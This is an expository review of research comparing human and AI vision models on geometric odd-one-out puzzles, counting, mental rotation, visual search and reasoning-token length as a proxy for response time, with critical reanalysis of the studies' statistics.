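In one puzzle, five pairs of lines are parallel and one is not. Only 24% of the young children chose the non-parallel pair, while 44% chose the parallel pair whose lines were furthest apart. Izard and Spelke conclude that preschoolers pick whichever image is most extreme in some respect, such as the longest or the smallest, rather than looking for a rule that five images obey.

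### Innate or learned

Researchers disagree about where these abilities come from. Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on both studies, is the best-known proponent of "core knowledge". Kinzler and Spelke (2007) propose that people are born with a few separate mental systems, for objects, agents, numbers and places, and that later learning builds on them. In *Natural Number and Natural Geometry*, Spelke describes such systems as innate, universal across humans and evolutionarily ancient, and includes one for the shapes of small forms. The Mundurucu results support this view because they make schooling an unlikely source of the shared pattern.

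But Mundurucu adults who have never had a geometry lesson have still had other kinds of experience, such as decades of looking at paths, houses and tools. Bower's *Geometric minds skip school* reports that the psychologist Nora Newcombe regards early experience of moving through space and acting on objects as fundamental to geometric knowledge. Dehaene and colleagues left open whether the knowledge is present in infancy or develops over the first years of life.

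Studies of infants only partly answer the question. Izard and Spelke cite experiments in which newborns could tell apart lines of different lengths and angles of different sizes. *Infants' sensitivity to shape changes in 2D visual forms* (2020) describes tests of 128 seven-month-olds, who detected changes in the shape of closed figures even when they saw the figures only briefly. These abilities cover a small part of the 43 concepts, and the seven-month-olds could have learned to detect shape changes from visual experience.

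Core knowledge does not imply that all 43 concepts are innate. Izard and Spelke argue that one early system handles length and angle in small flat figures but not sense (the difference between a figure and its mirror image), while another, used for navigation, handles length and sense but not angle. On their account, children have to construct full Euclidean geometry from these two systems.

Testing the learning account directly would mean raising children without normal visual experience, which would be unethical. In *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) propose using vision models instead. If a network trained only to name the objects in photographs also becomes sensitive to parallel lines and right angles, and does well and poorly on the same concepts as people, then experience may be enough to explain the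 human ability, and they argue that learning would be the simpler explanation. They started with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters.

### Turning similarity into a choice

In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2025) extended the test to eight models. Three were CNNs. Two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Of these, ViT was trained on labelled photographs and DINOv2 on images without labels. The other three were VLMs that match images with captions: two versions of CLIP, and ALIGN.

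None of these models writes an answer, so the researchers needed a rule for turning its internal vectors into a choice. They passed each of the six images through the model separately and recorded the vector from its last hidden layer. They then measured how similar the vectors were, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The image with the lowest average similarity to the other five counts as the model's choice.

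Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose images 1 to 3 each produce the vector (4, 3), images 4 and 5 each produce (3, 4), and image 6 produces (0, 5). Every vector has a length of 5, so the similarity of images 1 and 4 is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96.

| Image | Similarity to each of the other five | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0.96, 0.96, 0.60 | 0.904 |
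| 4 and 5 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96, 1, 0.80 | 0.936 |
| 6 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.680 |

Image 6 has the lowest average, so it is the model's choice. If image 6 shows the non-parallel lines, the model scores a point. If the vectors mostly reflect how far apart the lines are, the model could instead choose the parallel pair with the widest gap, the preschoolers' most common mistake.

This rule is a linking hypothesis, which assumes that an image looks odd to a person when its vector lies far from the others. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues applied a similar rule to photographs in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), comparing networks with people who had picked the odd one out of three pictures of ordinary objects. Those triplets have no correct answer, and people disagree often enough that no model could predict more than about 67% of their choices. The geometry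 puzzles have a correct answer set by their designers, and Wang and Varma score the models against it.

The link is less natural for puzzles meant to test concepts. Dehaene and colleagues anticipated the objection that people might solve them by visual dissimilarity alone. They replied that similarity judgements reflect deep properties of the mind, but they also ran a second test. They hid an object in one of three containers arranged in a triangle and gave participants a simple map that marked the correct container with a star. The Mundurucu chose the correct container 71% of the time, against 33% by chance, although the map was much smaller than the real layout and often rotated. Wang and Varma tested models only on the puzzles, where the rule requires only comparing images.

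A rule that picks the outlier also resembles what Izard and Spelke think preschoolers do. This resemblance might help explain why most of the models matched young children better than adults, who more often look for an abstract property.

The result also depends on which layer the vectors come from. Upadhyay and colleagues found that later layers of one CNN, ResNet-18, generally did better, except on geometrical transformations, where earlier layers did better. They also tried standard methods for detecting outliers and clusters, but these gave unstable results with only six images.

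### Scores and profiles

The table shows each model's accuracy and how strongly its accuracy across the seven classes correlates with that of each human group. Wang and Varma report accuracies of 37.7% for the young American children, 65.3% for the Mundurucu and 85.1% for American adults.

| Model | Type | Training images | Accuracy | Match with US children | Match with Mundurucu | Match with US adults |
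|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | transformer | 142 million | 48.9% | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| ViT | transformer | 14 million | 46.7% | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 1.3 million | 40.0% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 1.3 million | 37.8% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNet | CNN | 1.3 million | 37.8% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| CLIP, transformer version | VLM | 400 million | 37.8% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
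| CLIP, CNN version | VLM | 400 million | 33.3% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| ALIGN | VLM | 700 million | 24.4% | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The transformers match young children unusually closely, but their match with the other two groups is ordinary. Both transformers are much less accurate than the Mundurucu.

The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/45, but a model that gives one answer to each of 43 puzzles can only score a multiple of 1/43. DINOv2's 48.9%, for example, is 22 out of 45. Earlier results from Upadhyay and colleagues suggest why. Their ResNet-18 scores in the seven classes add up to 16 correct puzzles out of 43, or 37.2%, but they report an overall accuracy of 40%, which is 18 out of 45. The same gap of two appears for all nine networks they tested. They seem to have counted the two practice slides, on colour and orientation, and every network got both right.

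Wang and Varma used the same method and reported the same 40% for ResNet-18, so their totals probably include the practice slides too. If all eight models solved both practice slides, DINOv2 solved 20 of the 43 real puzzles (46.5%), ViT 19 (44.2%), ResNet-18 16 (37.2%), the better CLIP model 15 (34.9%) and ALIGN 9 (20.9%).

The children's 37.7% also needs correcting. It is the average of the seven class averages, so the three symmetry puzzles count as much as the nine on geometrical figures. The average over all 43 puzzles is 39.2%. After both corrections, the transformers still score higher than the children, but ResNet-18 drops from slightly above the children to slightly below.

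Upadhyay and colleagues made the gap between ResNet-18 and the children look much larger than it is by comparing the network's 40% with 62.8% for the children. The 62.8% is the share of concepts (27 of 43) on which the children as a group did better than chance, not the share of their answers that were correct.

### Whether language harms the match

Wang and Varma conclude that the VLMs are less sensitive to geometry than vision-only models and match people less well. This surprised them because dual-coding theory holds that people understand and remember information better when they take it in both verbally and visually. Their explanation is that matching images with captions teaches a model little about properties that captions rarely describe. The VLMs fell further behind vision-only models on topology and transformations than on distances and basic shapes, which are easier to put into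 words.

The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that language causes the harm is weak because the models also differ in image type, amount of data and training objective. ViT learned from 14 million labelled photographs and CLIP from 400 million images with captions. Isolating the effect of language would require training the same network on the same images with and without captions.

The differences also amount to only a few puzzles. The transformer version of CLIP solved four fewer than ViT and as many as two of the three CNNs. The VLMs do not always match people less closely, either. ALIGN, the least accurate model, matches the children more closely than any of the CNNs do, and the CNN version of CLIP matches the Mundurucu more closely than either transformer does.

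Correlations over seven classes are very unstable in any case. By the usual approximation, ViT's 0.93 has a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.99, and the 0.52 of CLIP's transformer version has one from about −0.38 to 0.91. The symmetry class has only three puzzles, so a single answer moves a model's score in that class by 33 points. In the class scores that Upadhyay and colleagues published, ResNet-18 got one symmetry puzzle right, and its correlation with the children was 0.52. If it had got that puzzle wrong, the correlation would have risen to 0.75. (Wang and Varma give 0.52 for ResNet-50 and 0.69 for ResNet-18. All three of their correlations for ResNet-50 are the ones that Upadhyay and colleagues gave for ResNet-18, so the two labels have probably been swapped.)

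Wang and Varma correlate only the averages for the seven puzzle classes, although Izard and Spelke published the children's accuracy on every puzzle. Comparing error patterns across all 43 puzzles would be much more informative.

Some evidence points the other way. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Campbell and colleagues in which both CLIP and DINOv2 showed human-like sensitivity to squares, rectangles and parallelograms, while ResNet-50 performed more like baboons. In the image-sorting work described earlier, people were closer to networks trained with language than to networks trained on images alone.

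Even if caption training does harm the match, that is weak evidence about current VLMs. Wang and Varma used only the image encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, so language could affect the result only through training. A VLM that writes answers can follow the instruction "find the odd one out" and reason about the images in words. Other researchers have since tested such models on odd-one-out puzzles with rule-generated figures.

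### Training compared with growing up

If learning explains the human pattern, a network might acquire the concepts in a similar way to children. Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts in Humans*, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They gave it the puzzles after each of the 90 training epochs, or complete passes through the photographs, and compared its progress with the 400 people aged 6 to 51 in Izard and Spelke's study, counting two epochs as one year of life. They chose a CNN because they could not find saved training stages of ViT or DINOv2 and lacked the resources to train those models.

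Overall accuracy rose for both people and the network, and the two curves had a correlation of 0.50, though people remained far more accurate. The abstract reports a developmental match for four of the seven classes, but the detailed results support only two, Euclidean geometry (0.50) and geometrical figures (0.54). The correlation is 0.23 for metric properties, which is not statistically significant, and −0.05 for topology. The network's accuracy hardly improved on chiral figures, symmetrical figures and transformations.

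Even the two clear correlations are modest evidence, because any two abilities that improve quickly and then level off will tend to correlate. The scale of two epochs to a year is also arbitrary. Wang and Varma chose it because 90 epochs map neatly onto 45 years, although people's accuracy levels off at about age 12.

Wang and Varma suggest that the three classes without improvement might belong to core knowledge or might need explicit teaching. The first suggestion fits the human data badly. Preschoolers were close to chance on symmetry and transformations, and the early system that Izard and Spelke describe for flat figures does not distinguish a figure from its mirror image. The training procedure offers a simpler explanation. It randomly flipped half of the photographs left to right and kept their labels, which trains a network to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same thing.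 This helps with recognising dogs but not with solving a puzzle about mirror images. Upadhyay and colleagues had already suggested that this kind of training makes networks insensitive to transformations.

The paper's second experiment used similarity differently, as a stand-in for response time. People are slower to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together (the distance effect). They are also slower when the numbers are larger (the size effect), so 8 and 9 take longer than 1 and 2. Both effects fit the idea of a mental number line on which larger numbers lie closer together. Wang and Varma showed the network images of one to nine shapes and treated greater similarity between two images' vectors as a sign of a slower answer.

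The effects were absent after the first epoch. The distance effect appeared with further training, along with a related effect of the ratio between the two numbers, although both were weakest for the most varied images, such as clip art. The size effect stayed small. This development resembles the way the number line sharpens in children, but Wang and Varma compared the network with the typical form of the human effects, not with children's measured response times.

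### Whether learning is enough

Wang and Varma see these results as support for the view that people may learn some geometric concepts "for free" while learning to see. If a system without built-in geometry can learn a concept from photographs, an innate system is not strictly necessary for that concept. This does not show that children learn the concept this way, since they might be born with something that a network has to learn. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that core knowledge might still help children learn from far fewer examples.

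Unlike children, the networks also learned only from still photographs, mostly by sorting them into categories, and had nothing like the moving and handling of objects that Newcombe considers essential. A network's failure to learn a concept is therefore weak evidence that children could not learn it from experience.

Success on these puzzles is also hard to interpret. The 2025 study did not test an untrained network, so it is unclear how many puzzles the models could solve through their structure alone. They may be able to solve some, since Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that untrained networks can show a form of number sense. Each concept also has only one puzzle, and Wang and Varma acknowledge that its odd image may differ from the others in some way unrelated to the concept.

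Networks allow experiments that nobody could run on children. Wang and Varma propose withholding certain kinds of images at chosen points in training to see which concepts fail to develop, but they have not yet run that experiment.

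## Complex figures, counting and mental rotation

Wang and Varma had to infer their models' choices by comparing vectors, because the models gave no written answers. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) gave odd-one-out puzzles to VLMs that write answers, and added a counting task and a mental rotation task. They wanted to explain why VLMs of the time could answer hard questions about photographs, yet miscounted a handful of shapes or couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. They propose that all these failures occur because the models do badly wherever people have to look at an image step by step.

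### Serial processing and response time

Serial processing means dealing with the parts of an image one after another, and counting is the standard example. People recognise up to about four to six objects almost instantly, without counting, which psychologists call subitizing. With more objects, they move their attention from one to the next and keep track of those already counted, so each extra object adds time.

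Like counting, mental rotation takes time. In 1971 Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two pictures showed the same object from different angles. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the two views, as if people were mentally turning one object at a steady speed until it lined up with the other.

Researchers can't observe these steps directly, so they use response time to estimate how many there are. If each step takes roughly the same time, a task with more steps takes longer. People also slow down to avoid mistakes, so response time can reveal extra work that accuracy doesn't show on items nearly everyone gets right.

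VLMs also work in steps, generating one token after another, but those steps consist of text. A model can write "first the red shape, then the blue one", but it has no obvious way to step through things it can't name. Budny and colleagues therefore predicted that VLMs would be least accurate on the items that take people longest. This linking hypothesis is unusual because it relates the time people take to the models' accuracy, whereas studies that count reasoning tokens compare people's effort with the models' effort.

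### Figures built from more and more parts

The odd-one-out puzzles came from Geoclidean, a small programming language in which Hsu and colleagues (2022) describe geometric concepts as programs. For example, a program might draw a circle and then a line that touches it at one point. Budny's group used 37 concepts, including parallel lines, right angles, squares and tangents. They measured each concept's complexity by the number of primitives (basic parts such as lines and circles) needed to generate it, which ranged from one to four.

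They made 100 puzzles for each concept, 3,700 in all. The odd image has the same parts as the other five, but two relations between the parts are missing. For example, a line that should touch a circle might cut through it. An accidental oddity in one image therefore matters far less than in the set that Dehaene and colleagues took to the Amazon, which had only one puzzle per concept.

Four VLMs took the test: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL. They received the six images in one picture, numbered in red, and had to reply with only a number. Each person did 50 puzzles, and at least 20 people judged each puzzle in a random fifth of the set.

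The models tended to do worse on the concepts that people found harder and took longer to answer. Across the 37 concepts, the models' accuracy correlated with people's accuracy at 0.75 and with people's response time at −0.73. As the number of primitives rose, people slowed down and the models made more mistakes.

Program length also predicts how well VLMs do, which complicates an older argument by Sablé-Meyer and colleagues. They found that people take longer over figures that need longer programs, and took this as evidence that people infer the program behind a figure, an ability they thought neural networks lacked. Either VLMs do something similar to people, or the slowing in people doesn't show that they infer programs. Budny and colleagues leave the question open.

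### Counting overlapping shapes

For the counting task, the researchers drew one to eight irregular shapes with three to five points each. The shapes were either well apart or heavily overlapping, with neighbours sharing 60% to 80% of their area, and either all one colour or all different colours. The researchers made 100 images for each combination of number, spacing and colour, or 3,200 in total.

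People were slower and the models less accurate when there were more shapes or the shapes overlapped. The reported correlation is −0.97, apparently between people's response time and the models' accuracy at each of the eight numbers of shapes. A correlation this strong is unsurprising, because a steadily rising quantity and a steadily falling one will always correlate at close to −1 over eight points.

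When the shapes overlapped, giving each its own colour raised the models' counting accuracy from 44% to 62% but did not make people reliably faster or more accurate. Budny and colleagues attribute this to the way VLMs count. If every shape has its own colour, a model can list "a red shape, a blue shape, a green shape" and count the entries. If all the shapes are blue, a written list doesn't show which ones the model has already counted. People can keep track of the shapes by attending to their locations, without having to name them.

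If that explanation is right, colour should help more when a model is asked to go through the shapes one at a time. The evidence is mixed. For overlapping shapes, colour added 18 points with the plain prompt and 20 with a prompt to count one at a time, so most of the benefit was present without the instruction. However, the models could have listed the shapes under the plain prompt too. Colour may also help earlier, by making the shapes easier for the vision encoder to separate. On the other hand, colour added 28 points for models trained to reason at length before answering, which fits the idea of counting by name. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had earlier found that colour made no significant difference to counting for most of the VLMs they tested.

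### Rotated letters

In the rotation task, people and models saw two letter-like characters and had to say whether they were the same character at different angles or mirror images. The researchers used 26 characters and 36 angles in steps of 10 degrees, with four versions of each combination, for a total of 3,744 pairs. They chose this task because a gradual turn is hard to put into words, so a model's text should help little.

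As the rotation angle grew, people took longer and made somewhat more errors. The models' accuracy fell much more steeply than people's, especially beyond about 75 degrees. For angles up to 90 degrees, the models' accuracy correlated with people's response time at −0.88. Averaged over all angles, the models scored 57% and people scored 80%; guessing would give 50%.

Preschool children and networks trained on randomly flipped photographs also had trouble with mirror images in the geometry puzzles. But a general inability to distinguish mirror images can't fully explain the VLMs' errors here, because they did better when the characters were at similar angles and lost the distinction as the angle between them grew.

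### Number of steps or plain difficulty

People take longer on tasks that need more steps, but also on tasks that are hard for other reasons, such as an unclear image, confusing instructions or two answers that look equally good. If the same problems also make tasks harder for VLMs, their accuracy will fall as people's response times rise, even if serial processing plays no part.

The clearest way to separate the two would be to check whether human response time predicts the models' accuracy once human accuracy is taken into account. A partial correlation does this. For response time T, model accuracy M and human accuracy H, it is

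r(T, M given H) = [r(T, M) − r(T, H) · r(H, M)] / √[(1 − r(T, H)²)(1 − r(H, M)²)]

In the odd-one-out task, r(T, M) is −0.73 and r(H, M) is 0.75. Budny and colleagues do not report r(T, H), the correlation between people's response time and accuracy, and the partial correlation between T and M, controlling for H, depends heavily on it. If r(T, H) were −0.5, the partial correlation would be −0.62, and response time would add a lot of information beyond human accuracy. At −0.8 it would be −0.33, about the smallest magnitude that would be statistically significant with 37 concepts. At −0.9 it would be only −0.19.

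Although the paper's theme is how people and VLMs diverge, a correlation of 0.75 across 37 concepts is a fairly good match and accounts for more than half of the variation. The paper gives no noise ceiling, but each concept's human score rests on about 400 judgements, so the ceiling is probably high, which would leave a good part of the variation unexplained.

The paper's own tables show that overlapping shapes lowered people's accuracy by almost 30 points, so it is also too generous to people when it says they kept their accuracy in hard conditions by taking more time. The next table gives accuracy for all items and for a harder selection made up of figures with three or four primitives, images with eight shapes, and rotations between 90 and 270 degrees. The VLM scores are averages over the four models with the plain prompt.

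| Task | People, all items | VLMs, all items | People, hard items | VLMs, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd figure out | 78% | 67% | 58% | 46% |
| Counting, apart, one colour | 99% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| Counting, apart, different colours | 99% | 91% | 94% | 75% |
| Counting, overlapping, one colour | 70% | 44% | 74% | 10% |
| Counting, overlapping, different colours | 72% | 62% | 74% | 15% |
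| Same letter or mirror image | 80% | 57% | 75% | 48% |

The odd-one-out puzzles give the serial hypothesis little support. On the hard items, people lost 20 points and the models lost 21, so the gap between them hardly widened. People were told to click as fast as they could, which may have lowered their accuracy somewhat.

When counting eight overlapping shapes, people were as accurate as their average across all the numbers tested, but the models' accuracy fell to 10% or 15%. If eight shapes were simply harder to count, people's accuracy should have fallen too. People seem to have counted the shapes one by one, with the same risk of error whether there were three or eight, and the models had no equivalent procedure.

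### Reasoning and image tools

Budny and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that the models fail because they can't work through an image in steps. If so, giving them a way to do it should help. Budny and colleagues first asked the models to reason step by step, which changed little, and then used three models trained to reason before answering: OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Finally, they ran o3 on only the hard items, 400 in all, in ChatGPT, where it could also crop and rotate the image with software.

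| Hard items | People | Reasoning models | o3 with image tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd figure out | 58% | 49% | 66% |
| Counting, apart, one colour | 97% | 79% | 100% |
| Counting, apart, different colours | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Counting, overlapping, one colour | 74% | 9% | 10% |
| Counting, overlapping, different colours | 74% | 29% | 28% |
| Same letter or mirror image | 75% | 48% | 89% |

Reasoning in text let models count separate shapes of different colours almost perfectly, which are the easiest to list. Tools also solved counting for separate shapes of one colour, since a model can crop each one out. They raised accuracy on mental rotation from chance to well above human level. Neither text reasoning nor tools helped models count eight overlapping shapes of one colour, presumably because a rectangular crop cannot isolate a shape that mostly overlaps its neighbours.

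The paper calls this causal evidence for the serial hypothesis, and the pattern fits. But the tools do more than add steps. Cropping also enlarges a region, so the encoder receives more detail, and rotating a letter in software performs the operation the model supposedly lacks. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the results for reasoning models are averaged over three models, while the results with tools come from o3 alone. Each counting condition had only 50 runs with tools.

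o3 is a doubtful model of human mental rotation when it rotates images with software. A program can turn a picture by 170 degrees as easily as by 10, so the method would not produce the well-known steady rise in people's response times as the angle increases.

### Binding features to objects

In a 2024 paper (not the one on squares and rectangles mentioned earlier), Campbell and colleagues offered a rival explanation, tracing VLMs' trouble with counting and other scenes of several objects to poor binding. Psychologists use "binding" to mean working out which features belong to which object. In an image with a red L and a green T, for example, the viewer has to match each colour to its letter. If a system represents the whole image at once, the features of different objects can interfere with one another, and it may report a green L that isn't there.

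This explanation also fits the counting results. Interference should be high among eight overlapping shapes of one colour, and lower when different colours make the shapes less alike.

The two explanations are hard to separate because people solve the binding problem partly by serial processing, attending to one location at a time and grouping the features they find there. The paper on serial processing also treats interference between objects as part of the deficit. We could tell the explanations apart if a model could bind features correctly in a single pass over the image. Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that one can in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, which takes in the whole image, to find a target such as a red L among red Ts and green Ls, a search task they modelled on Declan Campbell's work. It did well even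 with more distractors than in training, and clearly better than a model that looked at small regions in turn. So a VLM can learn at least this kind of binding without looking at one region at a time.

### Information that the language model does not use

Alternatively, the encoder may capture the necessary detail and the language model may fail to use it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded this about simple tasks such as judging whether two circles overlap, after finding that the encoder's vectors contained enough information for a correct answer but the connected language models still got it wrong. Budny and colleagues cite the finding to support their own hypothesis, but it could equally mean that the connection between the encoder and the language model needs better training, which would have nothing to do with looking in steps.

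In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea. They asked a VLM to describe each image in words, including the objects and their positions, then had the same model answer the original question from its own captions instead of the images. Models that had struggled with the images improved markedly. A model that writes an accurate caption must have extracted the information from the image, so its earlier failure came from a step between extracting that information and reasoning with it.

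Like reasoning in text, this remedy is limited by how well an image can be described in words. Weng's images showed everyday objects in one of four positions, such as a chair at the top right, which are easier to describe than eight overlapping blue blobs.

### Weak attention and spatial skills

Weng and colleagues used those images mainly to measure perception, attention and memory separately. In the attention tasks, the model had to pick out one object and ignore the others. GPT-4o scored 87% when the question named the object's category and 76% when it named the object's position, while people scored 99% on both. The smaller models scored between 55% and 72% on both.

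Choosing the object at the top right takes very little serial processing, yet a quarter of the answers were wrong, which is hard to explain if every failure comes from long sequences of steps. The results on the study's more complex tasks, which combined several operations over a series of images, are also hard to explain this way. GPT-4o coped with many steps when asked what the objects were but had trouble when asked where they were. On the most complex category tasks, it scored 84% and people scored 73%, while on the most complex location tasks, it scored 65% and people scored 75%. The human scores are uncertain by about 13 points either way.

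Budny's group could reply that their hypothesis concerns only steps that are hard to express in words, and the steps in these tasks are easy to express. But then the models may fail because they handle spatial information poorly. Counting overlapping shapes and rotating letters both depend on exact positions, so a model that represents position poorly would fail at them even if it could look at one thing at a time. The paper on serial processing acknowledges that it can't yet separate the two deficits and suggests testing a wider range of tasks to do so.

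### Models that look at small regions in turn

Madan and colleagues directly tested whether serial looking matters by building a model that does it. The model never receives the whole image. At each step it gets a small, sharp crop and a blurry view of a wider area around it, much like the centre and edge of human vision. It updates an internal memory, then chooses where to look next or gives an answer.

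In one of their tasks, the model sees switches scattered over a large image and joined by arrows, and must say whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even. In a second task, the model must follow the arrows while counting up or down, and each pressed switch reverses the direction of the count. The researchers trained on images with 2 to 10 switches and tested on images with up to 20 switches and on images of different sizes.

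The model that took glimpses stayed highly accurate on the longer tasks and the other image sizes. Qwen2.5-VL, trained on the same tasks with the whole image, did well on the numbers of switches seen in training but declined sharply beyond them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only a few examples, also got worse as the number of switches grew. They sometimes overlooked switches or misread arrows, and sometimes lost track of the count after reading everything correctly.

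The researchers then changed one thing at a time. A version of the glimpsing model that also received the full image at every step learned the training tasks just as well but failed on the longer ones. It seems to have used the full image to learn a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in its training. When models of several designs received identical glimpses, only the recurrent ones handled the longer tasks. Recurrent models compress everything they have seen so far into a memory, which they update at each step.

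In a more realistic task, models had to find where a curve crosses zero in a figure with several graphs. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with close-up views scored 82%, while a version with only the whole image scored 57%. On graphs with more crossings than in training, they scored 67% and 33%, respectively.

These experiments support Budny's claim that serial looking is useful. They are weaker evidence about why today's VLMs fail, because the glimpsing model learned by imitating an ideal guide that always looked in the right place. In the version without arrows, the model also marked each switch it had visited with a dot, which made training much easier. It is still unknown whether a model could discover such habits by itself. The study tested no people, so it is also unclear whether the model's number of glimpses rises with human response time.

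### How accurate models are on elementary visual tasks

The models in Budny's experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and accuracy on basic visual tasks has changed a great deal since. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 problems that need almost no language or knowledge, such as finding the different item in a grid, matching a shape to its shadow or following a tangled line from one end to the other. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%. Models did especially badly at connecting lines, which people do by tracing each one through the crossings. People solved 89.5% of those problems, GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.2%. The best model score for counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack was 20.5%, while people made no mistakes (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*).

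Most of that gap closed within about six months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). Some of the improvement probably comes from tools, because these models could run Python code to crop, enlarge or rotate an image, while the models tested in January could not. On ZeroBench, another set of hard visual problems, the same three models scored 17% to 23% without Python and 35% to 46% with it.

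Nobody has published a breakdown of the errors behind these newer scores, so it is unclear whether they occur on the problems that take people longest. At 90% accuracy, there are also only about 40 errors to analyse.

People still far outperform models on tasks that require inferring something from what is visible. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 human-written questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. The researchers excluded any question that could be answered from an enlarged crop alone, so the benchmark doesn't measure elementary seeing in the way BabyVision does. In October 2026 the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and people scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the images, so guessing from the wording of the questions explains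 very little of its result.

Many of the errors were still perceptual. When the researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, they attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. They attributed another 41% to failing to infer something out of view, and only 5% to faulty logic.

Tools also helped here. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it worked inside Claude Code, a program that lets it run code and inspect images repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% with similar software from OpenAI, the highest score in the study. Across the four combinations of model and software, mistakes about the size or fit of objects fell from 137 to 105, and missed visual cues fell from 154 to 110. Tools made almost no difference to how often models mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space, with 102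 such errors without tools and 101 with them.

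## Reasoning length as a stand-in for response time

Budny and colleagues used human response times to predict where VLMs fail. Comparing human effort with model effort would be more direct, but a single model call has no equivalent of human response time, because the delay before the answer depends more on the hardware than on the difficulty of the problem. Some researchers therefore count the reasoning tokens the model writes before it answers.

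Reasoning length, counted in tokens, can be measured only for reasoning models. Engineers train these models on problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. The models are not trained to match human response times, so any agreement is informative. Tokens and milliseconds are different units, so only the pattern within each system can be compared, such as which problems take longest.

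### Evidence from written problems

The main evidence for this measure comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model that takes only text. The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements about whether statements are consistent, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about short stories, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

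Within each task, the number of tokens correlated with the time people took, at 0.57 on average. Across the seven tasks, average tokens and average time correlated at 0.97. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic was the least demanding task and ARC the most demanding for both people and models.

The correlation of 0.57 comes from the more demanding test. It corresponds to about a third of the variation in how long people spend on items of the same kind, while the 0.97 is based on only seven points. de Varda (2025) also reported a correlation of 0.92 for single items pooled across all the tasks, but pooling reintroduces the large differences between tasks. A measure that separates quick sums from slow grid puzzles will correlate well with response times on the pooled items even if it doesn't separate easy sums from hard ones.

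The relationship between trace length (the number of reasoning tokens) and human response time is weaker on ARC, the only one of the seven tasks built from pictures. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data that de Varda's group had released for several other models. The rank correlation on ARC puzzles was between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which produces no separate reasoning.

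Wang also compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early, since the quickest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. People and models may therefore struggle with the same puzzles but differ in when they persist. The released data contain only one run per model on each puzzle, so the model result compares different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. On relational problems, however, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately.

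*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found the same correlation between human and model effort in abduction, or inferring an explanation. Arthur chose abduction because its difficulty can't be determined from a problem's formal structure. The correlation appeared in three models and was stronger when they could explore several lines of reasoning.

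### Visual search

To use reasoning tokens with images, Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, turned to visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other items (distractors). Human accuracy in the standard experiments is about 98%, because the display stays visible until the person responds. Difficulty therefore shows up almost entirely in response time, which psychologists describe with a straight line:

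response time = a + b × number of items

The slope, b, is the extra time each item adds. A slope near zero means that the number of distractors hardly affects response time, as if the viewer took in the whole display at once. A clearly positive slope is the usual sign of serial processing, although the slope alone doesn't prove that people inspect items strictly one by one. Wick calculated the same slope for models in tokens per item.

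The study used four kinds of search:

- In feature search, the target differs from everything else in one basic feature, such as a red T among black Ts. It seems to "pop out", and the human slope is close to zero.
- In conjunction search, the target is a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Neither colour nor shape identifies it alone, so the viewer has to combine them, and the slope is positive.
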